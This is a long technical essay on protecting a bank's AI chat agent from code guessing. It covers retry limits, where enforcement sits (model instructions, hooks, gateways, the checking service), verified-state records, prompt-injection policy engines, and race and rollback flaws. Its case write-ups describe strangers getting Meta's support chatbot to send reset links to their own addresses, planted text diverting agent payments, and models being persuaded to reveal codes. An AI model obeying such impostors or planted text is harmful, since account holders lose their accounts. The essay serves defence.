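The newest protocol is the most convenient for customers and the best of the three against a concentrated attack, but its default settings don't slow breadth-first guessing. Setting the number of free failures to zero would fix this, but every customer on an unfamiliar device would then have to solve a puzzle.

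### Puzzles that AI can solve

All these protocols depend on puzzles being hard for programs, an assumption that no longer holds. Pinkas and Sander cited experts who in 2002 expected distorted text to defeat automated attacks for many years, and Alsaleh and colleagues assumed in 2011 that attackers could solve only a small percentage of puzzles. In a 2023 test by Al Roomi and Li, an inexpensive automated solver consistently handled the puzzles on about 4,500 sites but failed on many others, so puzzles still obstructed simple programs at that time. Cai and colleagues noted in 2024 that solving tools may be more accurate than people, and that attackers can also pay people to solve puzzles. They concluded that a solved puzzle is no longer good evidence of a human and that puzzles mainly slow attackers down.

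Whether spreading guesses is still worthwhile for an attacker depends on the price of a puzzle solution and the kind of secret being guessed. If a solution costs a tenth of a US cent and every guess at a six-digit code requires one, a million guesses cost $1,000 for one expected success. If only 5% of guesses require a puzzle, the cost drops to $50, which is very little for access to a bank account. With popular passwords, 100 guesses at each account open 5% of accounts, so one success takes about 2,000 guesses and costs $2 even if every guess requires a puzzle. These costs fall in proportion as AI makes solutions cheaper.

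Making puzzles harder doesn't restore the old advantage. Alsaleh and colleagues observed that puzzles were becoming harder for people as programs improved. An alternative is to have the customer's device do a short calculation before each login, which takes the same work whether a person or a program is logging in. Pinkas and Sander objected that an honest customer may have a slow device and an attacker a fast one, and someone with many thousands of infected computers can run the calculations on those machines. The bank can use either method as a minor obstacle, but it shouldn't rely on them when estimating how many accounts will be stolen.

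### Counting popular guesses more heavily

A customer who mistypes a password usually enters something nobody else would try, while an attacker who sprays passwords tries popular ones. *StopGuessing* and *DALock* both use this difference. *StopGuessing* (2016) proposes larger penalties for a client, such as a network address, when its failed logins involve passwords that attackers often guess. It also blocks clients sooner when they fail on accounts with weak passwords, so customers with such passwords can make fewer mistakes. Most honest customers would notice nothing, but those who share an address with an attacker may be blocked.

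*DALock* (2020) keeps two counters for each account. One counts wrong passwords in the usual way and returns to zero after a successful login. The other adds up the estimated popularity of each wrong password, so it rises very little when a customer mistypes an unusual password. The account locks when either counter reaches its limit.

The popularity counter directly limits the risk because, as with PINs, the chance that a set of guesses includes the right password is the sum of the shares of customers who use each one. But *DALock* checks each password before adding to the counter, so the last guess before a lock can push the total past the limit. If the limit is 0.1% and 0.5% of customers share one password, a thief who tries that password once on every account opens 5,000 in a million. If the service bans every password with a share above 0.01% and the estimates are accurate, the thief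 can open at most about 0.11% of accounts, or 1,100 in a million. The ban also helps honest customers, who would otherwise be locked out at once if they entered a very popular password by mistake. These two effects may explain why *DALock* works particularly well with a short list of banned passwords.

Neither method helps with the bank's texted codes. Random six-digit codes are all equally common, so every wrong code gets the same weight and the popularity counter just counts failures. Weighting would be useful if the bank's agent also accepted a PIN, because a wrong guess such as 1234 is much more likely to come from a thief than a random mistake is. For codes, the bank has to rely on their length, the yearly limit on each account and the service-wide limit.

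### Lost signals behind an agent

Several of these defences need to know which device a guess came from. A login server might record the time, network address, browser type, username and outcome of every request, according to Herley and Schechter. In the bank's chat, the agent's software sends every request to check_code, which doesn't receive the customer's network address or browser type unless the software passes them on.

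Sharing the agent's address among its users can weaken a sound protocol. Suppose the bank applied the protocol by Alsaleh and colleagues to check_code and recognised machines only by address. When a customer enters a correct code through the chat, the server adds the agent's address to that customer's list of known machines. A stranger who opens a chat about the same account the next day also arrives from the agent's address, so the server treats the stranger as the customer on a familiar machine and allows 30 failures without a puzzle instead of three.

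Blocking suspicious addresses doesn't work either, because everyone using the chat reaches the bank from the agent's address. Blocking that address after a wave of guesses would shut out every customer in the chat, but exempting it would also exempt every thief who uses the chat.

The remedy is to send the details to the checking service without passing them through the model. The server behind the chat page can read the customer's network address, browser type and cookie, and store them with the conversation next to the account number. The software then attaches them to every call to check_code. The model does not need to see them and must not be able to fill them in, because a stranger could persuade it to pass on a false address. For the same reason, the checking service should accept forwarded details only from the bank's own servers or from a vendor that runs the chat for the bank.

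Some details will still be missing. A phone call or an email doesn't come with a browser cookie, and if a customer's own AI assistant contacts the bank, the address belongs to the company that runs the assistant. The software should mark such details as unknown, and the checking service should treat an unknown device as unfamiliar.

Unlike a login page, a conversation also shows how many accounts one person asks about. An honest customer normally asks about one account, or perhaps two if they are helping a relative. The bank could stop accepting codes in a conversation after failures on two different accounts, and apply a similar limit to each device. A thief can avoid the conversation limit by opening a new conversation for every account, so it only catches careless thieves, but it barely inconveniences honest customers.

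### Many conversations at once

Pinkas and Sander observed in 2002 that slow replies don't stop an attacker who can try many logins in parallel. If the attacker sends one attempt every 10 milliseconds, the server handles 100 a second, however long each reply takes. Likewise, an LLM agent may need several seconds to answer, but that delay doesn't limit the total number of guesses if the agent can hold thousands of conversations at once.

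Human staff used to impose an unplanned limit on guessing. If 50 clerks each check one code a minute, they can check at most 72,000 codes a day, and their managers would notice the queue long before that. An agent that holds 1,000 conversations at once, each at the same pace, checks 1.44 million codes a day, which is enough to steal more than one account a day on average. With a limit of 30 failures on each of a million accounts, an attacker could keep this up for about three weeks.

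The service-wide limit of 300 would take effect after 18 seconds, but only if all conversations add to the same total without delay. If each server kept its own count and the bank combined the counts once an hour, a thief could make 60,000 guesses before the limit took effect and would have about a 6% chance of getting into an account.

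## Placing the check between the model and the action

The bank still has to decide where to run a counter that tracks an account's attempts across every channel. It could put the limit in the model's instructions, in the program that runs the agent, in a gateway between the agent and the bank's systems, or in the service that checks the code. A cap of three gives very different protection in each place, because each covers some calls and not others.

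### Four places for the limit

A retry limit in the model's instructions takes almost no effort to add. But the model can apply it only to the text in its context, and the limit can fail if a customer is persuasive, the transcript is shortened or a new chat starts.

A *hook* is a script that the agent's own software runs before it carries out a tool call. *Middleware* does the same job as a layer of code inside the program. In an example from Anthropic, an insurer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to release new versions of a customer portal. A hook runs whenever Claude calls a release tool. It allows any release to the development system and usually asks a person to confirm releases to the staging system, where the insurer tries out new versions. It blocks a release to production unless the insurer's change system holds an approved ticket for that exact version. Claude supplies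 the ticket number, but the hook looks the ticket up, so Claude can't get a release approved by inventing a number.

Anthropic also lists ways around this hook. The script identifies each system by its server name, but whoever adds a server can choose that name, so a server named "development" could connect to production. The script also runs with the settings of the session that started it, so an engineer can change its result by changing those settings. Anthropic therefore advises having the production server check the ticket as well. The hook also works only if the agent cannot write to the records that the script reads.

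Customers can't change the settings of the bank's server, but the bank's hook would have a different gap, because it covers only the program it runs in. The website, the phone line and next year's replacement agent could all reach check_code without going through the hook. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes agent software with built-in permission checks of this kind and states that the software doesn't remove the need for secure tools.

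A *gateway* is a separate program that receives every agent's tool calls and forwards the ones it allows. A gateway that decides by fixed rules is a *policy engine*. A gateway can apply one rule to the chat agent, the phone agent and all their sub-agents, but only if the tools accept calls only from the gateway. If check_code also accepts requests directly from the website, those requests skip the gateway. The gateway also has to read check_code's replies, because a request contains the six digits but doesn't show whether they are correct.

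The checking service is the strongest place to enforce a retry limit because nobody can find out whether a guess is right without going through it. A hook or gateway counts only the guesses that pass through it, while the checking service counts every comparison with the real code, including those from a new channel or a forgotten test script. The service has no access to the conversation, so nothing said there can affect the count.

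| Place | What it can see | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The current transcript | Persuasion, lost text, a new chat | A line of text |
| Hook or middleware | Tool calls and results in one agent program | Other agents and channels, changed settings | A script for each agent program |
| Gateway or policy engine | Calls and results of every agent connected to it | Any direct route to the tool | Another service to run, and rules to maintain |
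| Checking service | Every comparison with the real code | Actions that don't require a code | Changes to a central system |

The checking service's main drawback is that someone has to change a central system, which may belong to another department or a vendor. If a vendor's product can't count attempts, the bank can write a small service that does, give it the only password to the vendor's product, and send requests from every channel through it.

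The other places are worth adding because they can do jobs that the checking service can't. If the model's instructions include the limit, the model can explain it to the customer. A hook can reject a five-digit code before it leaves the chat, or end a conversation in which the model keeps repeating a refused call. A gateway can enforce rules that involve several tools, such as a ban on number changes within a day of a password reset, and it gives the bank one log of everything its agents tried to do. None of them should keep a second count of wrong codes, because the two counts could differ.

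### A record that only the check can write

The checking service can limit guesses, but phone number changes happen in the customer database. The database therefore needs a way to verify, without relying on the model, that the customer has passed the check.

The bank can connect the two steps with a *verified-state record*, a database entry that check_code writes after a match and change_phone reads before it acts.

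| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 48213 | A customer who passes the check could change someone else's number |
| Conversation | Chat 9071 | A stranger in another chat could make use of the customer's success |
| Purpose | Change phone number | A code entered to see a balance would also allow a number change |
| New number | The full number | Text planted in a document could substitute another number after the check |
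| Expiry | 14:25 | An abandoned chat would stay open to whoever finds it |
| Used | No | One correct code would allow any number of changes |

In the bank's chat, the record would work like this:

1. The customer gives the new number, and the model calls send_code with it. The software adds the account number that it stored with the conversation.
2. The checking service texts a code to the old phone. The message states the purpose and the full new number, so the customer can see if either is wrong.
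3. The customer types the code, and the model passes it to check_code. If the account has tries left, the service compares the code. After a match, it writes a record that is valid for five minutes. After a mismatch, it adds one failure and writes no record.
4. The model calls change_phone, which has no fields for the model to fill in. The software again adds the account and the conversation.
5. The customer database looks for an unused record with the same account, conversation and purpose that hasn't expired. If it finds one, it saves the new number from the record and marks the record as used. Otherwise it refuses.

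This changes the earlier design slightly, because the model now supplies the new number before the check instead of after it. If the customer corrects the number, the bank has to send a new code.

The model can write "this customer is verified" any number of times without creating a record. To keep it that way, the bank should let only the checking service write to the table that stores these records. The agent's server shouldn't have write permission, and neither should any general-purpose tool the agent can use, such as one that runs database commands.

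How the bank phrases the rule also matters. Yu and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a fact blocks the call if the fact is missing, whereas a rule forbidding the call under some condition lets it through if nobody recorded the condition. The rule for change_phone should therefore require a record of success, not just check for a record of failure.

Yu and colleagues tested a similar principle with NOMOS, a policy engine that takes facts only from tool results and what the user writes, never from the agent's own claims. They ran it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can divert an agent from its task. In one version, the planted text also included claims that the account holder had approved the change and that the payee was already known. Of 144 attacks, 50 succeeded without the engine and none succeeded with it.

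In 7 of those 144 protected runs, however, the agent followed the planted text and paid someone the customer had paid before. The engine treated any payment to a known payee as one the user had requested. Yu and colleagues conclude that closing this gap would require a rule tying each payment to a request for that payment. The new-number field does this for the bank, because a correct code then approves one particular number.

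The bank should also be stricter than NOMOS about the user's words. They can show what the person in the chat wants, but they can't count as proof of identity, because that person may be the stranger.

### A published design, part by part

Salesforce's *Exercise 4*, a lesson for developers building agents on its platform, sets up customer verification for an agent that handles order problems and refunds. As in the Salesforce agent that Ozil describes, one action emails a code, another checks it, and the result sets a variable, here named IsVerifiedCustomer. When a customer asks about an order, a condition tests the variable and, if it is false, sends the conversation to the verification steps.

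| Part of the design | What controls it | Enforced by software? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the customer as verified | The output of the action that checks the code | Yes |
| Moving on to orders and refunds | A condition on that variable | Yes, inside the agent platform |
| Choosing whose orders to open | A stored customer ID | Yes, but the agent stores it too early |
| Fetching the customer's profile | A written instruction to wait for a correct code | No |
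| Limiting wrong codes | Nothing in the exercise | No |

The central idea is sound, because the model can't verify a customer just by claiming the customer is verified. The weak point is the customer ID, which the exercise saves in a variable named VerifiedCustomerId when the agent sends the code, before anyone has entered that code. The action that fetches the customer's profile uses this ID, and the only safeguard is an instruction to the model to wait for a correct code first.

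The published steps also don't set IsVerifiedCustomer back to false when the agent sends a code for a different customer. The two variables could then describe different people, one who passed the check and one whose orders the agent can open. Saving the ID and the result together in one record after a match would fix both problems.

After a wrong code, the instructions tell the model to return to the first step, which leads to a new code. This can repeat indefinitely unless the checking action keeps a count that the exercise doesn't mention. In the final test, the developer copies the code from the output of the action that sent it. That is convenient in a workshop, but in a live system the output should confirm only that the message was sent. If the model can read the code, a stranger might get the model to reveal it.

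The exercise has developers turn on "Enable API write access" for IsVerifiedCustomer. If this setting lets other programs set the variable, a company should turn it off or restrict it to the program that checks codes. The exercise also adds no check to the refund action itself, so a program that called the action directly might not need a code. Salesforce wrote this as a lesson, and a company would presumably add more safeguards before using it with real customers. But developers often start from such examples, and a developer who copied this one would have an enforced identity check but no enforced retry limit.

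### What policy engines can remember

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss a harmful series. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of several payments that each stay within a cap but exceed it together. Similarly, a fourth guess at a code differs from the first only because three wrong guesses came before it. Several recent policy engines therefore keep some history, though in different ways and mostly for a purpose other than limiting retries.

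Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a language model write a new policy for each task before the agent reads any outside material. The policy describes the permitted order of tool calls and can refer to earlier results. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy makes the agent read the list of invoices first, then allows a payment only to Acme and only for an amount on the list. The engine saves repeated calls and their results in a list, so a policy could count the mismatches from check_code and stop after three. But each policy covers a single task, so a stranger who opened a new chat would get a new policy with an empty history.

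*Trident* divides the work among three language models. One plans the actions without seeing untrusted text, one reads that text but can't act, and one writes the policies. Ordinary software checks everything they produce. A policy can include a permission with a fixed number of uses, such as one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file. A successful payment uses up the permission, but a refused one doesn't. Such a permission suits change_phone, which should work once for each correct code. It can also cap check_code, because a call that returns "no match" counts as a use, though a call with a correct code does too. The count covers only one task, as in Sapien. However, a rule can also read a fact from outside the task, so the bank's checking service could report whether the account has reached its limit.

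NOMOS derives its rules from a company's written policy instead of the user's request. A language model matches each sentence of the policy to a condition from a fixed list that people prepared, and software then applies the rules without a model. The user's confirmation covers only one change, so an agent that retries a failed change has to ask again. The published conditions don't include a count of failures across conversations. Someone would have to add that condition, and a tool would have to supply the count.

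The model can make mistakes when it turns sentences into rules. It turned a sentence about authenticating the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. The bank would make the same mistake if it required a verified-state record for every tool, because send_code and check_code have to work before a record exists. Yu and colleagues added automatic checks that catch such rules. Without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

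*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed call and its context to a short list of facts, each with a few possible values. One fact records where an argument came from, and another records whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. Software works out some of the facts and a language model extracts others, but fixed rules make the decision. Before anyone uses the rules, a solver searches for any combination of values that would break a security requirement. A limit on wrong codes would need a new fact, taken directly from the bank's counter, with values such as "tries left" and "limit reached".

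All four engines have results on AgentDojo, but the tests used different models and partly different tasks. In the table, loss is the drop in the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Engine | Attacks that succeeded | Loss of completed tasks | What it needs for three failures per account across all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiffany and colleagues, Sapien | 5–7% | 1–5 points | A tool that returns the account's count |
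| *Trident* | At most 0.1% | Up to 15 points | An outside fact that shows whether the limit is reached |
| Yu and colleagues, NOMOS | 0–3.6% | 5–76 points | A new condition and a tool that returns the count |
| Zhang and colleagues, ActGov | 0% | 4–14 points | A new fact taken from the bank's counter |

The figure for Sapien comes from a harsher test. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent and counted an attack as successful if the policy would have allowed it. By that measure, a plain list of allowed tools let through 13–17% of attacks. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools that the task needs, Sapien blocked 62–85% of attacks, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

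*Trident* also includes a harder set of tasks, in which the agent has to decide what to do from the same text that contains the attack. Without a defence, 13–68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With Trident, 3–5% succeeded if the user approved every request, and none if the user rejected each request that showed the attacker's action. The agent completed 54–74% of these tasks under attack.

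The lost tasks could matter more to the bank than the remaining attacks. The 76-point loss for NOMOS occurred in tasks on Slack, a workplace chat program, where honest requests often require the agent to act on names it finds by reading. The rules blocked most of these actions. Zhang and colleagues developed ActGov's rules on AgentDojo and then applied them to another benchmark, AgentDyn, where the agent completed 10% of tasks, compared with 77% without a defence. The bank would have to develop and test rules on its own customers' requests.

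Sapien was also slower, needing 43 to 100 seconds to write the policy for a typical AgentDojo task, a long wait in a customer chat. NOMOS, whose rules exist before the conversation starts, took about three millionths of a second per decision. The bank's rules are the same for every customer, so it has no reason to generate them during a chat.

Sapien, Trident and ActGov are also designed for a different threat, in which the user is honest and the attack comes from material the agent reads. In the bank's chat, the user may be an impostor, and a policy written to serve the user's request would then help the impostor. NOMOS starts from the company's rules, so it fits the bank better, but it still doesn't keep a lasting count of its own.

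As published, none of the four engines can enforce the bank's limit from its own memory. Each could enforce it if the checking service supplied the count, but a checking service that keeps the count can refuse the fourth code itself. If the bank can't change the checking service and needs to keep the count in a gateway, a short program with a database would be enough. The engines are more useful for controlling the agent's other actions, such as stopping a planted document from redirecting a payment.

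### How 20,225 Instagram accounts were exposed

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to email a password reset link. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* cites a Maine filing that dates the incident to 17 April and puts the number of accounts at 20,225. Meta discovered the problem 44 days later, on 31 May. The attackers targeted prominent accounts, including the Obama White House's, and short usernames that they could resell.

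Help Net Security mentions videos in which attackers ask a chatbot to link someone else's account to an email address the attackers own. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, people got the chatbot to send a verification code to such an address "simply by asking it".

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, states that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta instead blames a separate *code path*, another series of program steps that the request went through. That code was supposed to check that the address the user gave matched the one on the account. It didn't do so properly, and the system sent reset links to addresses that had never belonged to the account.

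Both descriptions can be accurate, since the assistant passed on an address that a stranger had typed, and the software behind it sent the link without a proper comparison. But they suggest different remedies. A more cautious chatbot would have turned some attackers away, and the others could have tried again with a more convincing story. A working comparison would have stopped all of them, whatever the chatbot passed on. Before it brings the tool back, Meta plans to repair the comparison at the point where account recovery begins, which puts the check in the software that sends the link, outside the model.

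A retry limit would have made no difference, because attackers needed only one request and didn't have to guess anything. *Two-factor authentication*, a second proof of identity at login, did protect some accounts. Attackers could reset the password of such an account but couldn't log in, because the login page required the second proof regardless of how the password had been changed.

Fewer than 20,225 accounts may have been stolen. Meta describes its figure of 37 users in Nebraska as an upper bound, since some owners may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. On the day it found the problem, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It then required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to prove their identity again.

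### Every path to the phone number

Instagram's rule was simple, and enforcing it was already a job for ordinary software. The rule failed because requests could reach the reset link through code that didn't apply it. Security engineers call the missing property *complete mediation*, which means that every access to a protected resource is checked. Yu and colleagues note that the principle predates AI agents. Three of the policy engines explicitly depend on it, since their security claims assume that no tool call can bypass the engine.

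The bank may have more ways to change a customer's phone number than its developers remember. The chat and phone agents call change_phone, but the app has a settings page, branch staff have a form, and the technical team probably has a tool for correcting bad data. A nightly import from another system may also overwrite the number. If only change_phone checks for a verified-state record, anyone who can reach the other routes can change the number without that check, and developers may later give a new agent one of those routes as a tool.

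The bank should therefore put the check in the one piece of software that saves phone numbers, and remove every other program's permission to save them. The settings page, the staff form and the import then have to go through the same check as the agent. Every change of number needs a record from an approved check, but the proof can vary. A customer who has lost the old phone can't receive a code, so a branch clerk might inspect a passport instead, and the branch system would then write the record.

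Some other actions have the same effect as replacing a customer's phone. Adding a second phone is as sensitive as replacing the first if the bank can send codes to either one. Changing the email address is just as sensitive if a customer can use it to reset the password. The bank can find these actions by asking what would let a stranger receive the next code or bypass it. Each action needs a verified-state record with its own purpose.

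A careful search may still miss a path, so the bank can compare the phone numbers that changed each day with the records that change_phone marked as used. A change without a used record means some program bypassed the check. At Instagram, a daily comparison of reset links with the addresses on file could have revealed the fault long before the 44 days ended.

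## Writing a counter that cannot be raced or rolled back

The checking service now keeps the bank's only count of wrong codes, so the limits of three a day and 30 a year depend on a few lines of code. Mistakes in those lines rarely show up in ordinary use. A program that stops someone after three tries when they enter codes one at a time may allow 150 tries when requests arrive together, and the count may return to zero if someone restores an old copy of the data.

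### The counter, line by line

The steps below are in pseudocode, with database commands in capitals. The table "tries" has one row per account, with counts of the account's failures in the last day ("recent") and the last year ("year").

```
 1  account = the number stored with the conversation
 2  if value is not six digits: return "bad format"
 3  UPDATE tries SET recent = recent + 1, year = year + 1
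        WHERE id = account AND recent < 3 AND year < 30
 4  if no row changed: return "no tries left"
 5  if value ≠ the account's current code:
        save and return "no match"
 6  in one transaction:
 7      UPDATE codes SET used = true
            WHERE id = current code AND used = false
 8      if no row changed: return "no match"
 9      UPDATE tries SET recent = 0, year = year - 1
            WHERE id = account
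10      write the verified-state record and save "match"
11  return "match"
```

Line 1 uses the account number that the software stored with the conversation, so every spelling of an email address leads to the same row. Line 2 rejects malformed values before they count as one of the customer's tries.

Line 3 takes one try from the allowance. The database checks both limits and raises both counts in a single *atomic* step, so no other request can change the row between the check and the update. It then reports how many rows it changed. If it changed none, the account has no tries left, and line 4 rejects the request without checking the code. A correct code gets the same rejection, because otherwise a stranger could keep guessing past the limit until the reply changed.

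Line 5 should compare all six digits of the value with the real code every time. *Overview about Attacks on Smart Cards* (Rankl, 2003) describes cards that stopped comparing at the first difference, so the time they took revealed how many leading digits of a PIN were right. With a similar leak, someone could find a six-digit code one digit at a time in at most 60 guesses.

Lines 6 to 10 handle a correct code in a *transaction*, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. Line 7 uses up the code, because NIST's rules allow each code to succeed only once. If two requests arrive with the same correct code, only one can change the row and write a verified-state record. Arcjet's *Security concepts* recommends the same kind of update for discount coupons, where zero changed rows means someone has already redeemed the coupon. Line 9 clears the recent failures and takes this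 attempt off the yearly total, which counts only wrong codes.

For a failure to stop counting after exactly 24 hours, the service has to store each charge with its time, which two plain numbers can't record. It locks the account's row, counts the charges from the last 24 hours and the last 365 days, adds a new one if both counts are below their limits, and releases the lock. A second request for the same account waits for the lock, so this is as safe as line 3.

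### Charging before comparing

Comparing first and counting only wrong codes, which may seem fairer, can leave a guess uncounted if something interrupts the program after the comparison but before it saves the failure.

According to Rankl, smart card makers have known since about 1992 that someone could cut a card's power during the PIN check to prevent it from recording a failure. A more refined version of the attack measured the card's electric current to see whether it was about to record one. The simplest remedy was to raise the counter before every comparison and lower it again after a correct PIN. Rankl also describes a more laborious remedy, in which the card writes to memory after every comparison, either to the counter or to an unused cell, so that the current doesn't reveal whether the PIN was wrong.

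The same mistake turned up in iPhones more than 20 years later. Chell (2015), in *Apple iOS Hardware Assisted Screenlock Bruteforce*, tested the IP Box, a phone repair device priced at about £200. It entered PINs over USB and appeared to cut the phone's power after each wrong one, before the phone had saved the failure. It worked even when the phone was set to erase itself after ten failures. Each try took about 40 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take about 111 hours.

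Owners with common PINs had less protection than that. AppleInsider's *New IP Box tool bypasses 10-try limit for PINs on older iOS* cites research suggesting that over a quarter of people use one of the same 20 PINs, and the device could try all 20 in about 13 minutes. The flaw affected iOS versions before 8.1.1.

A check can stop partway if the program crashes, the technical team restarts it to install an update, or, on some servers, the customer closes the page. If the service counts the attempt before running the check, an interruption can use up one of an honest customer's tries but can't give anyone an extra guess.

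The charge also has to take effect before the comparison starts. If a developer puts the whole check in one transaction, a later error undoes the charge. *Tearing Java Cards* (Hubbers, Mostowski and Poll, 2006) describes this flaw in an early sample program from Sun, the company behind the Java Card system for smart cards. A program could start a transaction, check a PIN and cancel the transaction, which restored the counter to its old value and allowed unlimited guesses. Some web frameworks can automatically put each request in a transaction, which would recreate Sun's flaw in the bank's service. The bank should therefore make sure the database has permanently saved the result of line 3 before line 5 runs.

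Sun fixed its program by using a special kind of write that a cancelled transaction doesn't undo. Hubbers and colleagues tested seven cards from four manufacturers and found that on six of them, removing the card during such a write could leave zeros or random values in memory. They soon produced a PIN with more than 100 tries left. Removing the card in the same way didn't break the cards' built-in PIN checks.

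Their repair keeps three copies of the counter and updates them one after another, so the program can recover the right value after an interruption. They confirmed it with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible sequence of events. A good database already protects single updates from these interruptions. The bank can still add a rule that makes the database reject impossible counts, such as a negative number of failures.

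### Fifty calls at once

A *race condition* is a fault that lets simultaneous requests get past a check that would stop them if they arrived one at a time. Suppose a developer replaces line 3 with three separate steps. The program reads the count, compares the code if the count is below three, and then writes back the number it read plus one.

Now fifty calls to check_code arrive together for an account with no failures. All fifty read a count of zero before any has written, so each goes on to check a different code. Each then writes back 1, so the count is 1 after the service has tested fifty guesses.

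The stranger can send another fifty guesses, which raise the count to 2, and then fifty more, which raise it to 3. The limit takes effect only after 150 guesses. If the yearly total has the same fault, it rises by only three a day and stops the stranger on the tenth day, after 1,500 guesses. That gives the stranger a 0.15% chance of success, fifty times the 0.003% the bank intended.

The program has to check the limit and add to the count in a single atomic step. If it reads the count first and adds to it later, all fifty calls still pass the check, even if the addition itself is atomic.

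| How the code counts | Guesses tested in the first fifty calls | Count afterwards | Guesses before the limit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, compares, writes back the old number plus one | 50 | 1 | 150 |
| Reads, compares, adds one atomically | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Checks the limit and adds one in a single step, then compares | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first two rows assume the worst timing. With the single step, the database runs the fifty updates one at a time. The count is already three when the fourth update runs, so it changes no row and is refused. Under some strict database settings, a simultaneous update may end in an error instead. The service can then safely repeat line 3, because it hasn't compared anything yet.

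Starting a race in an agent takes no special skill, because many models can request several tool calls in one reply and the software may run them in parallel. A customer who writes that the code is one of five numbers could accidentally cause five simultaneous calls. A stranger can also start a race by opening fifty chats at once.

Deliberate attacks used to be harder because requests sent together over the internet arrive at slightly different times. *Smashing the state machine*, which Kettle presented in 2023, removed most of that obstacle with a way to make 20 to 30 requests arrive almost at once. In batches of 20 sent from Melbourne to Dublin, the first and last requests typically started one millisecond apart, compared with four for the older method. Kettle reproduced one real flaw in around 30 seconds, while the older method took more than two hours. The gap that such attacks exploit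 often lasts only about a millisecond, so developers can't dismiss a gap because it is short.

Some software handles only one request per session at a time, which can hide the race without removing it, because fifty separate chats about the same account may still run at the same time. PortSwigger's *Race conditions* warns against using sessions to protect a limit stored in a database. It recommends the database's atomic operations, with uniqueness constraints as a second defence.

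Races can also mix up the contents of a message. Kettle asked GitLab, a service for software projects, to change his account's email address to two different addresses at the same time. GitLab set the confirmation's recipient first and read the message text from the database later, after the second request had changed it. Some messages went to one address with a valid link for confirming the other. The bank's send_code could fail in a similar way if two calls contain different new phone numbers, because the text message might show one number while the verified-state record contains the other. The service should save each code and its new number together in one row, never edit that row, and use it for both the message and the record.

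### Instagram's reset codes

In 2019, the security researcher Laxman Muthiyah found that simultaneous requests could get past the limit on guesses in Instagram's password reset. Instagram texted users a six-digit code that expired after ten minutes. In a test of about 1,000 guesses, roughly 250 went through and the limit stopped the rest. But Instagram never blocked him completely, and he could get many more guesses through by sending them at the same time from many network addresses.

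Muthiyah used 1,000 machines to submit 200,000 codes, a fifth of all possible values. He estimated that trying all one million would take 5,000 IP addresses and about $150 of rented computing. Facebook, Instagram's owner, fixed the flaw and paid him $30,000.

Instagram had a limit, but it mainly slowed down each sender. Sophos' *Instagram bug could have allowed anyone to take over your account* (2019) advised developers to defend the attacked account directly as well. Line 3 does this because all 200,000 requests would have had to change the same row, and only the first three could have changed it.

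### Recognising the same guess twice

An idempotency key lets the checking service count a guess only once against the retry limit, even if the network delivers it twice. The service can build the key itself from the conversation number, the number of the issued code, and the digits the customer submitted.

The service stores each key in a table with a *unique constraint*, a database rule that prevents two rows from having the same key. It adds the row in the same transaction as the charge in line 3, so it can't save one without the other. After the comparison, it saves the result in that row.

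| What arrives | What the service finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 482913 for the first time | No row | Charges one try and compares |
| The same request after a lost reply | A row with a result | Returns the saved result |
| The same request after a crash | A row without a result | Compares the same digits with the same issued code, free of charge |
| 482931 | No row | Charges one try and compares |
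| 482913 after the bank has sent a new code | No row | Charges one try and compares |

Repeating the comparison after a crash without counting another attempt is safe because the counter already includes the customer's guess. It would be unsafe if the key left out the issued code, because someone could then test the same digits against a new code without using another attempt.

If a correct code is delivered twice and the first delivery uses it up, line 7 changes no row on the second. The service should look for a saved "match" under the same key before it replies, or it will tell the customer that a correct code was wrong. A stranger who submits the same digits in another chat has a different key and gets no match.

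This design also helps customers who misread the digits and enter the same wrong ones again. Repeating a wrong guess reveals nothing new, so the service can return the saved result without counting another attempt. It can do the same when the model repeats a call on its own.

The service shouldn't store the digits in readable form while the code is valid. An ordinary hash, a scrambled version of the digits, gives little protection because someone who copied the table could hash all one million possible codes and look for a match. NIST recommends hashing stored passwords again with a secret key kept separately, and the bank can do the same with these codes.

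### Keys from the model and refunds after time-outs

If check_code had a field for the key, the model could fill it in wrongly. It might invent a new key when it repeats a call, so one guess would count twice against the customer's limit. Or it might reuse an old key for new digits. A service that checks for such reuse would reject the call, and the customer's correct code would go untested. Without that check, the service might compare the new digits without counting the guess, and a stranger who persuaded the model to keep using one key would then have unlimited guesses. Liu and colleagues found that the wording around a key can also sway a model's choice.

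Giving back an attempt after a time-out creates a similar vulnerability, because the checking service may have compared the code even though the customer never received an answer.

Suppose a stranger sends enough requests to slow the service, so that most replies arrive too late. If the counter refunds those attempts, the count keeps returning to its old value while the service keeps testing codes. If one is correct, line 10 writes a verified-state record even though the reply never reached the chat. The stranger can then ask the agent to change the phone number, and change_phone will find the record.

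The key makes such refunds unnecessary. After a time-out, the software sends the same request again and receives the saved result. If no result was saved, the comparison runs under the try already counted. The customer gets an answer and loses at most one try.

### Counts that someone can restore

A counter can record each attempt before the action runs, handle fifty simultaneous calls correctly, and still fail if somebody can replace it with an earlier copy. This is called a *rollback*, and agents are particularly vulnerable to it because their software often saves conversations to resume later.

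If the bank's agent keeps the number of wrong codes in the saved conversation, a crash can lose the latest failure, because the software reloads the last saved version, which may be older. Many chat products also let people edit an earlier message and continue from there. A stranger who enters a wrong code can edit that message, which restores the earlier count of zero, and can repeat this indefinitely. Copying a conversation also allows extra guesses, because each copy has its own set of attempts.

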